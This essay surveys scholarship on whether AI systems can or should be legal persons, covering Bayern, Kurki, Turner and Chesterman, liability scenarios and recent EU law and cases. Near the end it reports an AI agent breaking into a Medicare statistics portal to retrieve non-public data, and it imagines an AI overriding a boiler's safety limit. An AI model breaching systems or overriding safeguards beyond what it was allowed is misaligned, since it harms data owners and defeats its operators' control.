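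A company without members normally comes to an end. The model statute behind the LLC laws of more than twenty states dissolves it after 90 consecutive days without members. But in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, a short article for an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) argues that this is only a default rule, which the operating agreement can change or remove. New York's statute allows 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides.

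Matt Scherer, the critic Bayern answers at greatest length, doubts that courts would accept this. New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", and Scherer infers that a company that loses its last member is no longer an LLC. Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute expressly lets a company survive for a while without members. Virginia even allows an LLC to start with none. This answers the argument from definitions fairly well, but Bayern concedes that legislatures had more limited purposes in mind, such as companies that their creators set up in advance and hold until they need them. A judge who thought a permanently ownerless company absurd could still say that the legislature never intended one.

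Bayern also doubts that courts would get many chances to object. If a woman sells her house to an LLC, nobody has to show her its operating agreement, and it is hard to see why she should end up with both the house and the money because software made the decision. If the law requires an LLC to have members, the founder can create two companies, make each a member of the other and then leave both. If one state allows such companies, other states will generally respect its rules on their internal affairs. Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, wrote that the survival of the human race may depend on rejecting Bayern's premises. Bayern accepts that legislatures could prevent such arrangements by changing the statutes.

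### Why the subsidiary is only a peculium

Kurki uses the memberless company as a thought experiment and compares it with the subsidiary. He takes no position on whether Bayern has read American law correctly.

In ancient Rome an owner could grant a slave a fund called a *peculium*. The slave could trade with it and make contracts, and if the business failed, the owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. But the owner held title to whatever the slave acquired and could take the fund back at any time. Kurki thinks an AI that runs a bank's subsidiary is in much the same position. It can decide whether to sue a debtor or forgive the debt, and the subsidiary's debts are not the bank's. On the Orthodox View, that would be enough to make the AI a person. But Kurki calls the arrangement an extension of the bank's personhood, because the bank owns all of it and can end it.

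Kurki counts ordinary companies as legal persons even though shareholders own them, because a company with many members is an organised group with aims distinct from those of any one member, and usually no single member can dissolve it. He accepts that a one-person company such as Mary Inc. is therefore not a legal person, only a second platform for Mary. This is far from ordinary legal usage, since any court would call Mary Inc. a legal person. His distinction between the subsidiary and the memberless company is easier to accept, because it depends on whether anyone can take the business away from the AI.

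Kurki says that a slave who gained complete and irrevocable control of a company would become a legal person, though an odd one who could not marry. An AI in control of a memberless company would be a person for the same reason. On this view, the company is the platform and the AI is the person who acts through it. That could matter in Utah, where the law forbids courts to recognise AI as a legal person. Bayern could say that the court was only recognising an LLC, but an opponent could use Kurki's account to argue that it was recognising the AI.

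### Whose rights are they?

The memberless company creates a problem for Kurki's theory. A person in business needs claim-rights, such as the right to payment, but Kurki holds that normally only beings of ultimate value can have them, and the AI he has in mind does not have ultimate value.

He answers with the example of a foundation set up to preserve an old manuscript. Even if the members of its board do not care what happens to the manuscript, while in office they have an interest, as administrators, in working without interference, and that interest passes to their successors. Kurki thinks a single AI that replaced the board could hold the same claim-rights in the same capacity. Those rights would be based on the purpose of the people who thought the manuscript worth preserving. If the foundation's rules require the AI to be replaced with a newer model every five years, the old one loses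 its claim-rights when it leaves.

Kurki applies the same reasoning to a business example. A property tycoon owns land in the Blackacre District and wants to attract companies there, but he is so unpopular that nobody will deal with him. He creates AI Inc., gives it a large sum and the purpose of promoting economic activity in the district, and withdraws by Bayern's method. Elisabeth then signs a contract to pay AI Inc. $5,000. Kurki concludes that she owes the money to AI Inc. itself, because only its goals are directly set back if she fails to pay. She does not owe it to the tycoon, who benefits from the company's success only as every other local landowner does.

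### Idols, rivers and a runaway company

Kurki denies that a Hindu idol or a river can be a legal person, whatever a court or legislature says. New Zealand's statute on the Whanganui River is valid law, but scholars need not accept the legislature's description of what it has done. To show that a legislature's power to confer personhood must have some limit, Kurki asks whether it could confer personhood on a sip of coffee he once took. An idol has no interests and cannot act, so he attributes its property to the people who administer it.

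Raimo Siltala, a Finnish legal theorist, rejects this limit. He holds that the law needs only a priest or guardian to speak for an idol. *Hybrid theory of corporate legal personhood and its application to artificial intelligence* likewise assumes that anything can be a legal person, though it allows that there may be strong practical reasons not to confer the status. Kurki replies to Siltala that a rock has no will for priests to interpret, even if they sincerely believe they are interpreting it.

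Kurki is more accommodating towards AI Inc. Suppose a programming error leads it to use its money in ways that harm everyone, including the tycoon, and the law leaves it in place. It no longer serves any human purpose and has no ultimate value, but Kurki still classifies it as a legal person as long as the law enforces its contracts. No human administrator remains to whom the rights could be attributed, and he thinks the contracts would make little sense if Elisabeth owed her $5,000 to nobody. He also thinks a legal system that allowed this would probably be making a moral mistake.

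The two positions can be partly reconciled, because AI Inc. makes and performs contracts, which a river cannot do without its guardians. This explains how the runaway AI can have legal powers and duties, but not how it can have claim-rights. On Kurki's account, claim-rights need either a being that matters or a human project, and here there is neither. He seems to accept the AI's claim-rights because contract law would otherwise be hard to describe. A defender of river personhood could ask why legal practice should count for so much with the AI and so little with rivers.

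### Critics and later work

The most developed criticism comes from animal law. Fasel (2021), in *Shaving Ockham*, argues that Kurki misreads the leading advocates of animal rights, who know that welfare laws give animals some rights but connect personhood only with fundamental rights such as bodily liberty. Fasel thinks this simpler definition already explains why children and companies are persons while animals and slaves are not, which would leave little need for the Bundle Theory. He also questions whether there is only one bundle. In 2020 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court held that the Civil Code's definition of a person does not govern every area of Swiss law, and Fasel suggests that private and public law may use different concepts of a person.

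Fasel does not discuss AI, and his first proposal may be less helpful there. Whether an AI can sign a binding contract is a different question from whether anyone may destroy it, and Kurki's list of incidents separates the two. The second proposal fits AI rather well, since an AI could be a person in contract law and nowhere else.

Siltala (2021) complains in *Earth, Wind, and Fire, and other dilemmas* that Kurki's book never explains what we need the concept of legal personhood for. This is a fair question for a theory of separate incidents, because once we have decided whether an AI can own property, make contracts and pay damages, it is not obvious what we learn by asking whether it is also a person. Kurki partly agrees. He describes personhood as mostly a conclusion we draw from someone's legal position, although judges can use narrower categories such as "natural person" to tell which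 rights to expect. He also concedes that the Orthodox View is easier to explain and draws clearer boundaries. As a partial compromise, he now uses "legal subject" for anything that holds rights or duties and reserves "legal person" for something with a substantial bundle of them.

The 2023 book also adds a third dimension to his table, which measures how far the law holds the AI itself responsible for harm. Kurki then considers whether any machines are already persons. A Virginia statute gives delivery robots on the pavement "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian", and the philosopher David Gunkel has taken this to mean that they hold rights. Kurki reads the provision as shorthand for applying the same traffic rules, and notes that the statute uses similar language for bicycles. A driver who crushed one of the robots would presumably compensate its owner. Kurki dismisses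 the citizenship that Saudi Arabia supposedly granted to the robot Sophia as a marketing stunt. According to the University of Helsinki's *Defining legal agency*, his current project brings together researchers on AI, disability and other fields who have been discussing similar questions without knowing of one another's work.

Kurki's analysis of commerce relies on instrumental reasons, such as efficiency and the allocation of risk, not on whether an AI feels anything. But he ends the 2019 chapter by saying that many of its questions "will have to be reconsidered" if AIs ever become sentient.

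## Turner and Chesterman: should the law create AI persons?

Kurki takes no position on whether a state should make AI systems legal persons. Turner and Chesterman agree that a state could do it, but Turner thinks there is a good practical case for it and Chesterman thinks there is not. They disagree mainly about whether there is an accountability gap, meaning a harm for which existing law holds no person answerable.

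### Turner's practical case

In *Robot Rules*, Turner (2019) gives two grounds for AI personhood, either of which might be enough: it is hard to say who is responsible for what an AI system does, and AI systems may have moral rights, which personhood could help protect. Turner regards legal personhood as a fiction that serves a particular society's aims, so granting it to an AI would not mean treating the AI as human.

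Sentience matters mainly to the moral case for AI personhood. Turner considers four arguments for AI rights, based on pain, compassion, AI's value to humanity, and the merging of humans with machines. The first requires an AI that can suffer. But Turner leaves open whether AI has moral rights, referring to them with the qualifier "if any", and his practical case for personhood does not depend on them.

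Turner begins his case by claiming, in *Why we need robot rules*, that no existing legal framework determines who is responsible when an AI system makes a choice. It could be the programmer, the owner, the operator, several of them or nobody. He thinks it is getting harder to hold the original programmer responsible every time, because some AI systems now develop other AI and because ordinary users increasingly shape how a system behaves, which he compares to training a dog.

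Suppose a family spends two years training a household robot, which then injures a guest. To win a negligence claim, the guest must show that someone failed to take reasonable care. The maker says the robot was safe when it left the factory, and the family says nobody could have foreseen what it did. If both are right, the guest may recover nothing. If the robot were a legal person with money, the guest could sue it.

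Turner also considers whether personhood would encourage innovation, settle who owns what AI creates, and give AI "skin in the game", meaning something to lose. The AI person he has in mind would hold rights, obligations and assets, and could be identified through a public register, for example. In the newspaper article *Animals have legal rights, so why not AI?*, Turner adds that an AI person should still have human owners and directors, which distinguishes his proposal from Bayern's memberless company.

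Turner expects AI personhood to spread quickly if any country adopts it. A small jurisdiction such as Malta or Singapore might go first, and others would follow to avoid losing business. EU states already have to recognise companies registered in other member states.

### His answers to the critics

In April 2018, hundreds of AI experts signed an open letter against the European Parliament's idea of electronic persons. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, quotes the letter's claim that legal personality for a robot is "inappropriate whatever the legal status model". According to TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018), the signatories thought that a status modelled on natural persons would give robots human rights, and that one modelled on companies would wrongly imply that people represent and direct the robot.

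Turner answers the worry about human rights by arguing that legislators can choose among many possible rights, as they have done for companies. He would also require human owners and directors, which would meet the objection to the company model because there would be people behind the robot. But an AI person with human owners and directors is much like an ordinary company that runs on software, and it is not obvious what the new status would add.

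The critics Turner answers in most detail are Joanna Bryson, an expert on AI ethics, and two co-authors, who argued in 2017 that people would use AI persons to shield themselves from liability. They gave the example of the International Tin Council, which governments set up to support the price of tin. It ran out of money when the price collapsed, and its creditors could not recover the debts from the governments.

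Turner replies that people can also use companies to evade responsibility, yet nobody proposes to abolish companies, and courts instead pierce the veil in exceptional cases. The risk of abuse alone is therefore not decisive. But we accept that risk in companies because they have brought a great deal of investment, and anyone proposing AI persons would have to show a comparable benefit. The exceptions are also narrow. Turner cites *Petrodel v Prest*, the leading British case on piercing the veil, but there the Supreme Court declined to pierce it and reached the company's property on other grounds.

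Bryson (2026), in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, still rejects the idea. She argues that giving legal responsibility to something companies can manufacture and copy quickly would make it "just a vector of power for capital". Copying does make the problem worse than it is with companies. If registration were cheap, a firm could spread a risky business over ten thousand AI persons, each holding $100.

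### Why Chesterman says no

Chesterman thinks writers often overstate the accountability gaps. Software has made binding contracts for people and companies for years, and courts can resolve disputes over them without creating new legal persons. He cites a 2020 Singapore case about cryptocurrency trades that two firms' software made at roughly 250 times the market price. The court decided whether there had been a mistake by asking what the programmer knew.

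Even if AI personhood filled a gap, it would also move responsibility away from people and companies that are liable now. Makers and users, whom Chesterman expects to benefit most, would have a reason to transfer their risks to AI persons.

He also thinks the comparison with companies fails in an important respect, because a company is made up of human beings and acts through them, whereas an AI system is only made by them. In his foreword to Turner's book, Lord Neuberger, a former president of the UK Supreme Court, draws the opposite conclusion from much the same fact. He finds the argument for AI personhood logically attractive because an AI can act on its own initiative and a company cannot. Neuberger's point is a good one if personhood is meant to recognise independent actors. Chesterman's matters more if it is meant to make people take care and pay for harm, because the threat of losing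 their jobs or their liberty can deter a company's directors, and an AI has no people inside it who could be deterred in this way.

Deciding which systems would qualify is another difficulty. AI systems vary by degrees, and Chesterman sees no meaningful category among them that the law could recognise. A legislature could incorporate every autonomous vehicle and every program that screens job applications, but it would have to decide how personhood applies to a system that runs in many places at once. Turner accepts that identification is a problem and mentions the film *Her*, in which what seems to be one AI companion turns out to be many.

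Chesterman's last complaint is that many arguments for AI personhood depend on the "android fallacy", the tendency to think of AI systems as if they were human. The term comes from the law professor Neil Richards and the roboticist William Smart. Experiments have repeatedly found that people are more likely to attribute moral feeling to a machine if it looks human, speaks naturally or just has a name. Chesterman suggests that the open letter may commit the same fallacy when it assumes that a status based on natural persons must include every human right.

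### Reasons that concern the AI itself

Chesterman takes inherent reasons seriously. He notes that the law long denied full personhood to slaves and married women. Some writers admit that the only ground for excluding a sufficiently advanced AI may be that humans make the law and favour their own kind. But courts have refused personhood even to chimpanzees, which he thinks is a bad sign for AI personhood. He does expect laws against abusing lifelike "social robots", but these would reflect people's feelings about the robots rather than what goes on inside them.

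Chesterman thinks the strongest claim now made for an AI on inherent grounds is that it should own what it creates. In 2019 the inventor Stephen Thaler applied for patents naming an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. The British patent office accepted that DABUS had made the inventions but refused the applications because the law required the inventor to be a natural person. The European Patent Office rejected a comparison between employees and AI systems, saying of the latter that "they are owned". Chesterman finds these decisions formalistic, but he does not think the law needs AI owners, since a machine will work without the prospect of a patent. In December 2019 a Chinese court protected an article written by Dreamwriter, a program developed by Tencent, by awarding the company 1,500 yuan.

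In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) concludes, as he did in 2020, that most legal systems could make AI a person, but that none has to and, for now, none should. He concedes more readily than before that AI strains the law, writing that accountability "begins to buckle" when a trading algorithm can wipe a trillion dollars from markets in minutes. But he thinks existing law can be adequate in the short term if legislators make code traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require financial security for potential harm. If necessary, they could create corporate structures for AI systems, provided any limit on liability was transparent. Such structures would be fairly close to Turner's AI company with human owners.

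The larger change is his treatment of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human beings in almost every field. In 2020 he asked whether bringing AI systems into the legal order early might teach a later superintelligence to share human values. Now he also doubts that law could govern such a system at all, because licences and penalties work only if the state can compel obedience. He sets out four options:

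- A state could reserve personhood for human beings and their institutions.
- It could ban the creation of self-aware or self-replicating machines.
- It could let AI act for people in limited fields such as trading, but never in its own name.
- It could join an international charter that kept national rules in step.

Chesterman would reconsider if a system ever showed "sustained consciousness, empathy, and accountability", a much higher standard than sentience. An AI that could suffer but not answer for its conduct would fail it, and so would a newborn child. Chesterman, like Kurki, criticised the New York chimpanzee ruling for relying on a test that infants would fail. The same objection seems to apply to his own test, at least if it is a test for protection rather than responsibility.

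### Who pays for a $5 million fire?

Suppose a manufacturer registers its building-management AI as a legal person, becomes its only owner and gives it $1 million. The AI overrides a boiler's safety limit, and the resulting fire does $5 million of damage to neighbouring homes. For the table, suppose also that the manufacturer is solvent, that the neighbours are uninsured, and that an AI person must pay for any harm it causes, whether or not anyone was at fault.

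| Arrangement | The AI pays | Others pay | The neighbours bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI person with limited liability | $1 million | Nothing | $4 million |
| The same, but a court pierces the veil | $1 million | Manufacturer: $4 million | Nothing |
| AI person with minimum capital of $3 million | $3 million | Nothing | $2 million |
| AI person with $4 million of compulsory insurance | $1 million | Insurer: $4 million | Nothing |
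| No AI person; claim against manufacturer succeeds | Nothing | Manufacturer: $5 million | Nothing |
| No AI person; claim against manufacturer fails | Nothing | Nothing | $5 million |

If the neighbours would otherwise have won their case, limited liability saves the manufacturer $4 million at their expense. Chesterman and Bryson fear this kind of liability shield. A court could remove it by piercing the veil, but only if it found abuse. If the chance of that were one in ten, the neighbours could expect to recover just $400,000 more on average.

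A minimum capital requirement works only if the legislature correctly guesses the size of the accident, and it ties up money that is usually not needed. Insurance is cheaper. If a fire like this had a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, the insurer's share would cost $40,000 a year on average, before its expenses and profit.

But compulsory insurance does not require AI personhood. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must pay the victim when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, even though the car is not a legal person. Turner objects that the insurer can then claim against other parties, so the question of responsibility has only been "kicked down the road". That is true, but by then the victim has been paid, and the remaining dispute is usually between companies.

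The last row of the table is the best argument for Turner. Ordinary liability helps the neighbours only if they can prove their case, but the AI person pays them $1 million without proof of fault. On average, the neighbours do better with the AI person only if their chance of winning against the manufacturer is below 20%. A legislature could let them sue both, but the manufacturer would then have little reason to create the AI person.

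The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, has raised AI personhood as a "radical" option. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports that the Commission asked whether AI persons should have owners and whether those owners should have limited liability. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Should AI be given legal personality*, the Commission mentions as one possible advantage that separating the AI's liability from the developer's could encourage innovation, but Chesterman objects to this separation.

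### Is there a gap in 2026?

For physical harm in Europe, the gap is about to narrow. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, so the maker of a defective AI system is liable even if it was not careless. When courts decide whether a system is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. They can order the maker to disclose evidence, and if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can presume that the system was defective or that the defect caused the harm, once the claimant shows that this is likely. The neighbours in the example would probably have a much better than 20% chance under these rules. But the directive covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so nobody yet knows how well it will work.

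It also excludes purely financial losses, such as an investor's loss when her AI agent sells her shares at an absurd price. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made a wider range of fault-based claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Neither measure made AI a legal person. According to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, an expert group had already advised the Commission that legal personhood was unnecessary for liability purposes.

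Courts have had little difficulty finding a defendant when a company uses AI to deal with the public. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the decision as a direct refusal to treat an AI system as separate. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue a product-liability claim against the maker of a chatbot that her son had used before his suicide.

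The more autonomous an AI agent is, the harder it is to fit into existing law. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, is designed for simple tools under someone's control and independent actors who are persons, and that an AI agent is neither. This supports Turner's account of the problem, but as a remedy the article proposes better ways of tracing fault to human beings.

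The breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 is a useful test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but did not notify the government until 10 September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

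The company that ran the agent is known, so there is a possible defendant, but criminal intent is hard to prove. The lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age (*Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, 2026) that an AI agent cannot hold intent or knowledge because it has no legal personality. A prosecutor would have to prove the fault of whoever deployed it, which he thought would be "very difficult" if the agent acted in ways its operator did not direct or foresee. Civil liability is easier to establish. King & Wood Mallesons advises in *Agentic AI rogue agents real liability* that Australian organisations will in many cases be liable for what their AI agents do.

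Turner could fairly cite the breach as a wrong for which perhaps nobody is criminally responsible. But it is hard to see how personhood would help. A court could convict the agent only if the law also defined what counts as an agent's intent, and a fine would be pointless unless OpenAI had given the agent money. Parliament could more easily make it an offence for a company to let its agents break into other people's computers, whether or not the company intended it, and require prompt notice of any breach.

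Turner's case would be stronger if injured people regularly proved that an AI system had harmed them but still lost because no person or company was at fault and the product was not defective. It would also be stronger if AI agents caused harm and nobody could trace them to an owner, though a register might solve that problem without personhood. If claims failed because nobody could work out which system caused the harm, an AI defendant would be no easier to sue than a human one. Chesterman's position would be stronger if most victims received compensation under the new European rules and insurers were willing to cover AI agents at a reasonable price. It would be stronger still if a country created AI persons and their owners left them with too little money to pay for the harm the AI persons caused.
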